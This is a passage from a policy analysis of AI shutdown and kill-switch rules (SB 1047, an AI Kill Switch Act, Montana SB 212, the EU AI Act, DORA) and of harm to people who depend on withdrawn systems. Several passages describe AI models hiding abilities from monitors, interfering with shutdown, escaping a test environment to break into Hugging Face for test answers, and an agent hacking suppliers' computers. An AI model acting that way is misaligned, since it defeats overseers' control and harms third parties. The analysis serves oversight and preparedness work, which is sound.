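Those times measure how long a person takes to start driving, and driving well may take much longer. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. At 30 metres per second, a typical motorway speed, a car travels about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than a kilometre in 35 seconds.

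In *"Take over!"*, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those given five seconds acted sooner but generally drove worse. Merat and colleagues found that drivers steered more steadily when the automation switched off at regular intervals than when it switched off because they had looked away from the road. This is some of the most direct evidence that an expected stop is easier to handle than an unexpected one.

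A plan to "revert to human control" should therefore allow time for people to reach an acceptable standard, which may take much longer than logging in. Air France 447's pilots took the controls at once, but the aircraft still crashed. An employer could run a drill with the AI system switched off and record both when staff start work and when their error rate returns to normal.

Driving experiments probably overstate how well people in other jobs could take over when an AI system is shut down. Most participants drive regularly outside the laboratory, and one person is enough to drive a car. Office staff may never have done the AI system's work by hand, or the workload may have grown beyond what they could handle without it.

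### Companions that changed or disappeared

People who use AI for company can lose something their own skills cannot replace. In February 2023 Luka removed erotic role play from its companion app, Replika, without warning. Many users said their companion had become cold or seemed like someone else. Luka restored the feature in March for customers who had joined before February. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) studied users' online posts and ran surveys and experiments. They found that users who felt their companion's identity had changed were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less. The app kept running throughout, so a partial restriction can feel like a complete loss to people who use the restricted part.

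Another companion app, Soulmate, closed completely at the end of September 2023, after about a week's notice. Banks (2024), in *Deletion, Departure, Death*, collected written accounts from 58 users. Some were indifferent, while others described intense grief and compared the closure to a death. The notice gave users time to say goodbye and save conversations, but Banks had no comparison group that lost the app without warning, so her study can't show whether the notice reduced users' distress.

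The largest such withdrawals involved a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT's menu when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, then restored it to paying customers within days after an outcry. Lai (2026), in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Some people had built their work around the model and others were emotionally attached to it. Lai found that taking away users' choice helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest.

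These studies show that some people were distressed, but not how many, or whether the loss made anyone ill. People who felt nothing had little reason to post about it or to fill in a survey about grief. None of the studies compared diagnoses, hospital visits or suicide attempts before and after a withdrawal. In a better study, researchers would give a random sample of users a standard depression questionnaire before the company announced a closure and again in the following weeks, and compare them with users of an app that stayed open. Even then, severe reactions could be too rare to detect.

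Keeping a companion available can also do harm. Critics had accused GPT-4o of flattering users and encouraging delusions, and several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with the model contributed to suicides. Courts have not yet established whether they did. If the allegations are right, restoring GPT-4o in August relieved some users' distress but left others exposed to a dangerous product for another six months. The users most upset by its removal may also have been among those most at risk from using it.

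### Notice and transition since GPT-4o

After the August protest, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice if the company retired GPT-4o. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given how many people use ChatGPT, that could still be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI had also added settings that let users make newer models sound warmer or more enthusiastic, partly in response to complaints about losing GPT-4o. The settings might help someone who missed GPT-4o's tone, but probably not someone who regarded it as a particular companion.

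Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, tried a more gradual method with teenagers. In October 2025 it announced it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit in stages. A declining limit gives users time to build other routines while reducing their exposure to any harm from the chats. No one has tested whether it causes less distress than a fixed closing date.

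Both measures are voluntary, though some lawmakers have proposed requiring companies to give notice when they end a companion service. For someone attached to an AI companion, the most useful preparation may be help from another person, because a month's notice doesn't guarantee that they will have anyone to talk to when the service ends.

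## What laws and bills say about the damage a shutdown can do

A law on shutting down AI systems can require someone to weigh the disruption at the time of the shutdown, or require people to prepare for one beforehand. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, mainly took the first approach. Montana's legislators considered requiring preparation as well, but dropped most of those requirements before their bill became law.

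### How SB 1047 would have worked

SB 1047 would have applied mainly to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The developer would have had to "take into account, as appropriate" the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but only when using that capability (section 22603(a)(2)(B)).

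A developer could have complied by briefly considering the risk and then cutting everyone off. The clause doesn't require the developer to shut down more slowly, warn users, provide a fallback or find out in advance who depends on the model. If a developer has to act at short notice and has no list of the hospitals using its model, it can't take much into account.

Another part of the bill might have filled some of this gap. It required each developer to write a safety and security protocol before training began, describing when it would carry out a full shutdown and how it would meet its other obligations under the bill. Those obligations included the disruption clause, so the protocol arguably had to explain how the developer would weigh disruption. The developer also had to publish the protocol with limited redactions, review it every year and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor to check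 compliance. A hospital could have read the published protocol before relying on the model. But a developer might have met the requirement with one sentence promising to consider its infrastructure customers.

The bill defines a full shutdown as stopping all training of the model, the model itself and every derivative that the developer controls. Derivatives include exact copies, versions with a modest amount of extra training, and versions combined with other software. The disruption clause mentions the risk of stopping "particular covered model derivatives", which suggests that a developer might treat the version a power company uses differently from the rest. However, leaving that version running would not count as a full shutdown under this definition.

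This could have caused trouble because developers had to implement their protocols as written. If a protocol required a full shutdown whenever the model broke into another company's computers, a developer that left the power company's version running would have violated it. To be able to make that exception, the developer would have had to write it into the protocol beforehand.

The duty did not extend to copies that the developer no longer controlled. In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi points out that a company that released an open model would not have had to shut down other people's copies, so anyone running one would have kept it. thezvi adds that this could be a serious problem if an open model ever needed to be stopped.

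### Whose losses counted in SB 1047

The disruption clause covers only critical infrastructure, which the bill defines as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety "in the state". It would probably have covered a large hospital in California but not one in Nevada, even if the same shutdown cut off both. It also would not have protected a small accountancy practice or someone attached to an AI companion.

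Another provision of SB 1047 would have encouraged developers to stop immediately. It would have barred them from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, with no exception for a wind-down. In the first wind-down example, the best notice period was 11.4 hours, which leaves about a 1.1 percent chance of the $5 billion loss during that time. A developer giving that notice would have had to argue that the risk was reasonable because stopping immediately would do more harm. The word "unreasonable" leaves room for that argument, but a cautious lawyer might have advised against relying on it.

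The penalties would have been hard to apply to a careless shutdown. The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty from a developer only if its violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. If a patient died after a developer cut off a hospital, the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer failed to consider the risk, and a short memo written during the emergency might have defeated the claim.

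The bill gave some protection against one-sided contracts by voiding any term that waived liability for a violation of the bill or shifted that liability to a customer. Standard terms that exclude a supplier's liability for suspending its service, like the ones Mondaq quotes from Anthropic, would therefore not have protected a developer that ignored the disruption clause, though they could still have protected one that considered the disruption and shut down anyway.

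Federal agencies might have been better protected from a shutdown than other customers. The bill's requirements on developers did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract, so an agency whose contract guaranteed uninterrupted service might have kept using a model after a state hospital lost access to it.

California would also have learned little about the damage that shutdowns do. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but the definition covered events that raise the risk of critical harm, such as theft of a model or the failure of its controls. A developer would not have had to report a shutdown that stopped a thousand businesses from working. The required risk assessments would have left out shutdowns too, because they covered harm from a developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model, but not from its withdrawal.

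### The duty on computing clusters

SB 1047 also applied to companies that rent out large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, section 22604(a)(6) required the cluster's operator to be able to promptly shut down any resources that customer used to train or run models. That section has no disruption clause.

It is odd that the bill did not require cluster operators to consider the harm a shutdown could cause, because an operator usually knows less than the developer about who depends on a model. The bill required the operator to ask for the customer's identity and business purpose, but not what services its models supported. If a customer ran a dangerous experimental model and an ambulance dispatch system on the same cluster, the operator would have needed the ability to stop both, but would have had no duty to consider the effect on the ambulance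 service first.

An operator's power to stop a model matters most when the developer can't or won't stop it, and the decision would then fall to someone with no duty to consider disruption. Perhaps the drafters expected the developer to weigh the disruption and the operator only to carry out the developer's instructions.

The cluster duty concerns a single customer's resources, so other tenants could keep working, whereas proposed amendments in the United Kingdom would allow a whole data centre to be shut down. The bill that contained the cluster duty also required only that the operator be able to shut down a customer's resources, and left the operator to decide when to do so.

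An earlier version of California's SB 1047 required the operator of a computing cluster to be able to shut down "in the event of an emergency". Amendments proposed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), replaced those words with a description of the customer's resources. In the final bill, an operator that broke the cluster rules faced a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a cap of $10 million for related violations. A developer could face a far larger penalty for one violation, but only if it caused harm or an imminent threat.

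### Where the disruption clause came from

The disruption clause entered SB 1047 between mid-June and mid-August 2024. The committee's text for its June 18 hearing includes the duty to be able to shut down promptly, but not the clause. The clause was in the bill by the time thezvi wrote his guide, after a round of amendments in August.

BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists three amended versions in that period, dated June 20, July 3 and August 19. The June 20 version should contain the text that the committee had just approved, so the disruption clause probably first appeared in one of the other two. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, describes 19 changes. The clause is not among them, though Calvin could have left it out as too minor. The most likely date is therefore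 July 3, the day after the Assembly's Judiciary Committee approved the bill with amendments.

It is unclear who asked for the clause. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected to the shutdown duty, but the objection the privacy committee quotes is about open models and liability for uses that a developer can't control. Anthropic sent its own proposals in a letter dated July 23, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). If the clause was already in the July 3 version, that letter can't have been its source. Without an explanation from whoever proposed the clause, a court would have had little help interpreting "as appropriate".

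The June version of the bill allowed the Attorney General to ask a court for a full shutdown after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Calvin explains that the bill as amended in August no longer named shutdown or deletion as remedies, though courts could still grant injunctions. A judge could probably still have ordered a developer to stop a model, but the disruption clause bound only developers, so the judge would have weighed the effect on hospitals under the ordinary rules for injunctions.

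The amendments also dropped a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division. In the June version, it would have issued guidance on which AI events were likely to amount to a state of emergency and what the governor could then order. This guidance could have helped hospitals and utilities prepare for a shutdown. Calvin lists three of the Division's duties that moved to another agency, and emergency guidance is not among them.

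### The AI Kill Switch Act: rules made in advance

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would give the federal government a much larger role. It would cover companies that offer AI systems through a hosted service or similar connection and earn at least $500 million a year from them. The system must also have used more than $100 million of computing power in development.

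A company that builds products on someone else's model could also qualify, because the bill includes operators of systems that incorporate the technology. The company would have to be able to shut down its own product, and it would also lose that product if its supplier shut down the model.

The bill would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue rules within 90 days of its becoming law, acting through the Director of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. The rules would require each company to be able to stop its system from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

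When writing these rules, the Secretary would have to consider requiring a graded set of responses, an idea that O'Brien and colleagues had developed for AI companies in 2023. The measures are:

- slowing the system, or limiting users' access or the computing power it gets;
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities;
- suspending it;
- shutting it down;
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

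Moving operations to a backup would help the people who depend on a system most, and California's SB 1047 has no equivalent measure. The Secretary must also consider whether any of the measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. This requirement is broader than the clause in SB 1047, which applied only to a full shutdown. Slowing a model can also do serious damage, for example if an emergency call centre suddenly gets answers after two minutes instead of two seconds.

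But the Secretary only has to consider these things, and could comply by thinking about backups and then requiring nothing more than an off switch. The rules would also bind the AI companies but not most of their customers, so they could require a supplier to keep an earlier model ready but couldn't make a hospital practise working on paper.

The 90-day deadline would make careful rules harder to write, because it leaves little time to find out which hospitals, banks and utilities depend on each system. The bill gives the Secretary 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, so companies might have to build their stop functions three months before the government explained how to use them safely. But the Secretary would have to issue rules every year, so later versions could correct early mistakes.

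### The AI Kill Switch Act: emergency orders

The test for an emergency order is different. After a "covered incident", the Secretary may order a company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", but must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill does not require anyone to weigh the order against the harm it would do.

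Suppose a model that dispatches ambulances in three cities hides one of its abilities from a monitoring system. The Secretary would have to decide how serious and urgent the concealment was, and could also consider the ambulances but would not have to. The bill lists four actions that an order may include, the same four that companies must be able to carry out. Moving users to a backup is not one of them, but the list is open-ended, so the Secretary could probably order it.

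One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. Three other kinds require no damage: interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealing something from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues, outside testing, a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A coding agent that edited a file after its operator had told it not to might technically qualify. The proportionality requirement would then be the main protection against an unnecessary shutdown.

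Because these early warning signs count, the government would not have to wait for a disaster, but it could not issue an order merely because it expected an incident. The bill also excludes anything that happens in structured testing. The researchers' discovery that prompted the Fable 5 directive probably would not have qualified. The government would then have needed another power, such as the export controls it used, and the bill's protections for users would not have applied.

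The bill's protections are fairly weak. A company that receives an order must notify each operator and user "to the extent practicable", as soon as practicable, and explain how the order might affect them. The bill sets no minimum time between the notice and the stop, so a customer could receive the notice after the service had stopped. A supplier's notice would also reach its direct customers more easily than the people who rely on those customers. The company must preserve the model's trained parameters and its operating records, which at least makes it possible to restore the service later.

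A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and a failure to decide counts as a refusal. If an order arrived at 5 p.m. on a Friday and the company petitioned on Sunday evening, it might not get an answer until the following Friday. Even if it won, its customers would have spent a week without the service. But suspending every order as soon as a company objected would be dangerous, because a model that was helping an attacker could keep doing so until the Secretary decided.

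The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. The bill gives customers no such rights. A hospital that thought an order endangered its patients would have to persuade its supplier to object, or find another legal route.

Breaking the emergency provisions could cost a company up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. For a company just reaching the $500 million revenue threshold, $20 million is 4 percent of annual revenue. The duty to notify users is in the same subsection as the power to order a stop, so failing to notify them could apparently bring the higher penalty too. A company that kept serving a hospital for six hours after an order to stop would face the same maximum as one that carried on for profit. When setting the amount, the Secretary would have to consider the circumstances and any good-faith effort to comply,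 which might help the company that was protecting patients.

After each order, the Secretary must report to Congress what incident occurred, what action the order required and which company it bound. The bill does not require the report to cover how the order affected users, so an agency could issue several orders without anyone in government recording how much disruption they caused.

### Duties on organisations that use AI

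As introduced, Montana's SB 212 (2025) would have required any organisation that controls critical infrastructure with AI to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. The bill included nearly the same disruption clause as SB 1047. The organisation would also have needed a policy with a fallback for keeping the facility running without the AI.

Requiring companies that depend on an AI system to have a fallback puts the duty on those who know most about what would fail. A water company knows how long its pumps can run unattended and which of its engineers can operate them by hand, while the model's developer may not know that the water company is a customer. A fallback also protects the company's users whether the AI stops because of a government order, a contract dispute or an ordinary outage.

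The legislature removed most of this before passing the bill. The enacted law keeps only the requirement for a reasonable risk management policy, which must consider recognised guidance such as NIST's AI risk framework. A water company might well include a fallback in its policy, but the law does not require one.

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". Article 15 requires the system to be robust and lets its provider achieve this through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but doesn't itself make such plans mandatory.

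How far Article 14 protects those who rely on an AI system depends on what "safe state" means. If the term refers to the thing being controlled, as Kopetz holds, a system that manages a water supply would not be in a safe state if its software halted correctly but the pumps ran dry. A regulator that looked only at the software might accept that halt. The article also concerns a stop by the person overseeing the system, and doesn't deal directly with a supplier in another country withdrawing the model the system runs on.

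Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The article has no clause about disruption, though "as appropriate" may let a provider repair a system rather than withdraw it when many people depend on it. The duties on high-risk systems apply in stages, some time after the Act came into force.

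US and Australian cybersecurity agencies issued guidance in 2025 on using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. It advises operators to keep people involved in decisions and to include fail-safe mechanisms, so that an AI system can fail without disrupting critical operations. This advice is close to what Montana's legislators removed from their bill, but following it is voluntary.

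China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services cover a different group of dependents, the users of products such as companion apps. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 called for measures such as advance notice or a public statement when a provider withdraws a feature. Users might then get some warning, as Soulmate's users did. Neither American bill would require advance warning for them, because SB 1047 considered only infrastructure and the AI Kill Switch Act allows notice after the service stops.

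### How fast each text requires a stop

The table separates parts of the same law where they treat dependents differently.

| Text | Status | Who decides to stop | Speed required | Treatment of dependents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, developers | Passed August 2024; vetoed September 2024 | The developer | Able to stop "promptly" | Developer considers disruption to critical infrastructure, "as appropriate" |
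| SB 1047, computing clusters | As above | The cluster's operator | Able to stop "promptly" | No provision |
| AI Kill Switch Act, rules | Bill introduced in July 2026 | The company, within rules set by the Secretary | Left to the rules | Secretary considers graded measures, backups and disruption |
| AI Kill Switch Act, emergency orders | As above | The Secretary | Left to the order | Company notifies users as far as practicable |
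| Montana SB 212, as introduced | Amended before it passed | The organisation using the AI | Human control within a reasonable time | Disruption clause and a fallback policy |
| Montana SB 212, as enacted | Law since 2025 | The organisation using the AI | None | Risk management policy |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Adopted in 2024; high-risk duties apply in stages | The person overseeing the system | None | Halt in a safe state; backup plans optional |
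| US and Australian guidance | Voluntary; issued in 2025 | The operator | None | Fail-safe mechanisms that protect critical operations |

None of these texts gives a deadline in hours, so companies have room for a wind-down when the danger is moderate but can't be sure how long they are allowed to take. A regulator might accept a delay of several hours, like Anthropic's in cutting off Fable 5, if the company spent the time moving hospitals to another model, but penalise the same delay if the company spent it arguing about whether to comply.

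SB 1047 also set no deadline for deciding to shut a model down. It required developers to be able to stop a model "promptly" once they had decided to. A developer with that capability could have debated for a week while a dangerous model kept running, then switched it off in a minute without warning. Its customers would have been exposed to the danger for a week and had no time to prepare for the shutdown.

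## Should a stop mandate require a gradual stop?

Most of these laws and bills let a company or an official decide how fast a stop should be, so people are still arguing about the right speed. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. *What is a kill switch* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that California Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, told a panel of experts in September to consider a kill switch.

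Some people want a dangerous system to be stopped immediately. Others would restrict it in steps and shut it down only as the final step. A third group would keep the power to stop it immediately but prepare its users to cope with losing it.

### Immediate cessation

*An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), a university student's opinion piece in The Progressive, calls for legal authority to shut down a dangerous AI system "the moment a crisis begins". ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, wants a similar power in Britain. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a proposal by the MP Alex Sobel to let a minister order data centres to shut down during an AI emergency. Sobel argues that superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike. The student's article takes the stricter position, because ControlAI calls the power a last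 resort, which leaves room for milder measures first.

One argument for an immediate stop is that any delay gives a dangerous system more time to do damage. The amendment defines superintelligence partly by its ability to "escape human oversight". A minister who thought a system had that ability would have little reason to give a day's notice before shutting it down.

Another argument is that an exception for disruptive shutdowns would protect the most widely used systems. A start-up with 500 customers would have to shut down its model within the hour, while a company whose model answered hospital phones could argue for weeks before stopping. Developers would then have a reason to sign up hospitals early.

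The best reply is that a law can delay a stop without exempting any system from it. For example, it could let ambulance dispatch use a system for 12 more hours, then require a full stop however many people still depended on it. Signing up hospitals would then delay a developer's shutdown by only 12 hours. But 12 hours is far too long if the system is copying itself to other computers, so this reply works only for systems that can be contained in the meantime.

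### A graded stop

Lieu is the main supporter of a graded stop. In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), he describes his bill's approach as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". He criticises the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the government had no option between doing nothing and causing a worldwide shutdown.

His co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, emphasizes control more. In the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Moran says people must "keep the capability to control the technology we build". The release also cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, which is a separate question from how fast a company should use it or what it should do for customers.

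The best argument against this requirement is that a graded response takes time and information, which are scarce in an emergency. Someone has to work out what the system is doing, choose a restriction and check that it works. In O'Brien and colleagues' third scenario, essential users kept their access for four hours while staff analysed the fault, and they continued to receive irrelevant answers during that time.

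Lieu's own leading example also fits a graded response poorly. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lieu says they were looking for the answers to the test and carried out tens of thousands of actions. Slowing the models down would only have made the break-in take longer.

His bill might not have covered the incident. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill excludes structured testing and concerns systems that companies offer to others. But the U.S. House of Representatives text defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and a lawyer could argue that an agent that had escaped was no longer in one.

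### Preparing for an immediate stop

Most advice on preparing for a shutdown is for businesses. Guccione told ITPro that continuity planning should treat the loss of a model as "an operational imperative in its own right". Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* tells companies to design their systems so that work continues if a supplier has to go offline. Neither proposes a law requiring this. Montana's SB 212, as introduced, came closer because it would have required a fallback for critical infrastructure.

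Some opponents of a kill switch also favour preparation. In the University of Florida's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, the lawyers Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue that the switch would not solve the problem and would create new risks for critical infrastructure. They want regulation to focus on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. Nguyen is more doubtful that a switch can work for agents than for hosted models. He explains in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that the program surrounding an agent may be only 20 to 30 lines long and can run anywhere.

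But resilience doesn't remove the need to stop a system. If an AI system is attacking a power grid, a hospital's backup generator protects its patients while the attack continues against everyone else.

The best objection to requiring preparation is that preparation may never be complete. Staff leave, software changes, and a fallback that worked in March may fail in October. If the law allowed a stop only when all users were ready, any unprepared user could delay it. A regulator should therefore be able to fine or help an unprepared hospital, but should not postpone an emergency stop because the hospital isn't ready.

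Preparation has an advantage over a gradual stop when nobody knows how dangerous a system is. In the wind-down model, having a substitute ready to run cut the cost of an immediate stop from $200 million to $50 million, whereas a gradual stop helped only if there was time for one. The two can also be combined, since a prepared hospital can still use any notice it gets.

### A graded rule for three systems

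A workable rule could have three steps:

1. Immediately cut off any function that could do serious harm before people could intervene, such as controlling equipment or reaching other companies' networks.
2. Let functions that only give people information continue under supervision, if losing them suddenly would do more harm than keeping them.
3. Set a deadline when deciding to stop the system, and stop everything when it passes.

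The table applies this rule to three invented cases. The time limits are illustrative, since the right limits depend on the fault and the available fallbacks.

| | Writing assistant | Adviser to grid operators | Agent on outside networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops first | The faulty function | Any direct control of equipment | Network access and passwords |
| May continue | Ordinary writing, and downloads of saved work | Forecasts, shown beside those of an older program | Nothing the agent does; other customers' use of the model, if they are not at risk |
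| Who decides | The developer, unless a regulator steps in | The shift supervisor, within a limit set by the regulator | Whoever detects the problem first |
| Longest delay | 30 days | 4 hours | None |

Suppose the writing assistant sometimes tells people the wrong dose of a medicine. The developer can block medical questions within an hour and let people keep writing letters while it retires the model. Taking thirty days to retire it is acceptable only if the block works. If users keep getting around the block, the developer should withdraw the whole assistant the same day, because most people can write a letter without it or use another assistant. Someone who uses the assistant for company may need more help, but that is a poor reason to leave others at risk of an overdose.

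The grid adviser forecasts demand for electricity and recommends which power stations to start. Engineers discover that it has been hiding information from the software that monitors it. The operators first disconnect it from any equipment and stop following recommendations they can't check themselves. They may keep its forecasts on the screen for up to four hours while extra staff come in. The shift supervisor chooses when to shut it down within that limit, because stopping just before the evening peak would be harder than stopping after it.

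The operators could also run more power stations than they expect to need, in case the forecasts are wrong. An extra 500 MW for four hours, at $50 per megawatt-hour, would cost $100,000. At the lower value of lost electricity in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, that is worth paying if it prevents a blackout of just 10 megawatt-hours. Four hours may be too short if the grid operator has no older forecasting program, but the operator should have discovered that before relying on the model.

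In the last case, a firm tells its purchasing agent to find cheaper suppliers, and the agent starts breaking into suppliers' computers to read their prices. Nobody should need permission to cut it off. The firm can revoke the agent's passwords, the model's developer can block its requests, and the data centre can disconnect its machine. Blocking its requests to one model may not be enough, since the agent could switch to another. Whoever stops the agent should preserve its records so that investigators can tell which companies' computers it broke into.

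Checking whether an alarm is real takes time too. According to the AI blogger Alex Goryachev, OpenAI told 31 members of Congress in a September letter that its staff have 30 minutes to verify an automatic alert. An agent that takes one action a second could take 1,800 actions in that time. For an agent on outside networks, it would be safer to suspend its connections automatically and use the 30 minutes to decide whether to restore them. A false alarm would then interrupt the firm's purchasing for half an hour.

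### How to prepare

Guccione recommends that a business first list where it uses AI models in critical work, which suppliers that work relies on, and which data and systems are connected to it. For each use, the business should also record how long the work can wait and how long a changeover would take. A clinic that can delay a referral letter by two days needs no special arrangement for it. If the same clinic uses AI to spot urgent test results, it may need a replacement within minutes.

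Next, the business has to set up a fallback and test it at a realistic workload. If staff can handle only a fraction of each day's messages, they also need a way to pick out the most urgent ones.

Selective stop controls can reduce the work that a fallback has to take over. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends listing all agents, dividing them into small groups and giving each workload its own identity. A company can then revoke one agent's access without stopping the rest. A model supplier can likewise cut off specific customers or functions. But a supplier may lack the control that an order requires, as Anthropic did in June when it could not separate users by nationality.

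Notice should reach both software and people. An automatic message can switch a customer's software to its fallback, while a call to a named person on duty lets staff prepare for what the software can't do. The supplier should remove the AI system's ability to act before sending any warning the system might react to.

Finally, the business has to practise. Google learned this from Chubby, an internal service that helps programs on many machines coordinate, for example by agreeing which one is in charge. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, reports that the global version of Chubby failed so rarely that other teams built services that relied on it never failing. When it did fail, those services failed too, often in ways that users noticed.

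Google's solution was to stop Chubby from being much more reliable than promised. If no real failure had brought its availability below the target in a quarter, engineers took it down deliberately. These outages exposed unreasonable dependence on Chubby soon after a team had created it, when it was probably easier to fix. A 99.99 percent target would allow about 13 minutes of downtime in a 90-day quarter.

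Wu's records show that AI suppliers already fail far more often than that, so their customers would learn little from another 13 minutes of downtime. A better drill would remove one model for a full working day. Google could also impose outages on its own teams because it both suffered the disruption and got the benefit, but an AI supplier that deliberately interrupted its customers might lose them to a rival.

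Customers can avoid that problem by running the drill themselves. A hospital could block its own connection to the model, with extra staff present, and restore it if a patient was at risk. It might begin on a quiet afternoon with a week's warning, then try a busy day, and later give no warning.

### What the EU requires of banks

The European Union already requires similar preparation from banks, insurers and other financial firms. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers their use of outside technology suppliers, which can include AI suppliers. Firms must keep a register of their contracts with these suppliers and have an exit plan for any service that supports a critical or important function.

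Under DORA, a firm's exit plan has to identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move its data and work to another supplier or bring them back in-house. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business or harming the service its clients receive. It must also test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically.

DORA also lets financial supervisors require firms, as a last resort, to suspend their use of a critical supplier. The supervisors must first consider whether the suspension would threaten the continuity of the firms' business. The AI Kill Switch Act would place no similar explicit duty on officials issuing an emergency order.

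An exit plan may work only if the exit is orderly. DORA requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service, but a supplier that receives an emergency order may be unable to do that. A six-month plan for moving to a new supplier won't help a bank on the first evening of a shutdown. The bank will need the contingency measures that DORA also requires, such as a simpler system that can approve small payments and hold large ones for staff to review.

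### Who should carry the duty

The developer usually knows most about the danger and can stop the model for everyone. But the developer may not know that a software company has sold 40 hospitals a product that uses the model. A deployer, the organisation that puts the model into use, knows what would fail without it. Goryachev notes that a company running agents on someone else's model can shut down only its own use of that model.

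It makes sense to divide the duty the same way. The developer should provide selective controls, keep an earlier model ready where that is safe, and warn customers of a stop. The deployer should list its uses of the model, maintain fallbacks and run drills. A company between the two, such as the one that sold software to the 40 hospitals, should pass on warnings and tell its customers which model its product uses.

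The developer also needs information from deployers to decide whom to help first. Each could report how long its most urgent work can continue without the model and still keep the details of its business private. But all of them will claim that their work is urgent. A developer could reduce false claims by giving priority only to organisations that submit the results of a recent drill. A hospital that had never run a drill would then wait longer for help, so regulators would have to find such hospitals before an emergency.

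Contracts can settle some of this without a new law. TechTarget advises chief information officers to consider writing the ability to intervene into their contracts with AI suppliers. A legal minimum would help small firms most, since they can rarely negotiate their own terms.

A legal duty can also burden small firms. Suppose an accountancy practice with six staff spends 16 hours listing its uses of AI, and all six spend half a day on a drill. That takes 40 hours, about 0.4 percent of the practice's annual working hours. A practice with two staff would spend about 0.7 percent, because the list takes nearly as long to write. Both might also have to pay for a second supplier.

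The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider the burden on small businesses when updating the definitions of who is covered. But the bill's initial threshold of $500 million in revenue already excludes small developers. The law would affect most small firms as customers, and this provision doesn't address the cost of losing a service or preparing to lose it.

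A mandate could limit the burden by requiring fallbacks only where a failure would seriously harm someone outside the firm. A care home that uses AI to schedule medicines would need a fallback, while a shop that uses it to write advertisements could decide whether to have one. Small care homes could share a fallback if it could serve all of them at once.

Supporters and critics disagree about the effect on larger companies. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network says in the press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office that developers who can shut down their agents "will ship faster". He relies on an analogy with car brakes. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the bill could put American companies at a disadvantage. He compares it with the rules that he blames for holding back commercial drones.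 Neither estimates what a shutdown capability would cost.

Thierer also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's requirements and go no further. A law that required only a written plan would encourage this. Requiring drill results would reduce the problem, though companies might schedule the drill for the easiest possible day.

### False alarms and misuse

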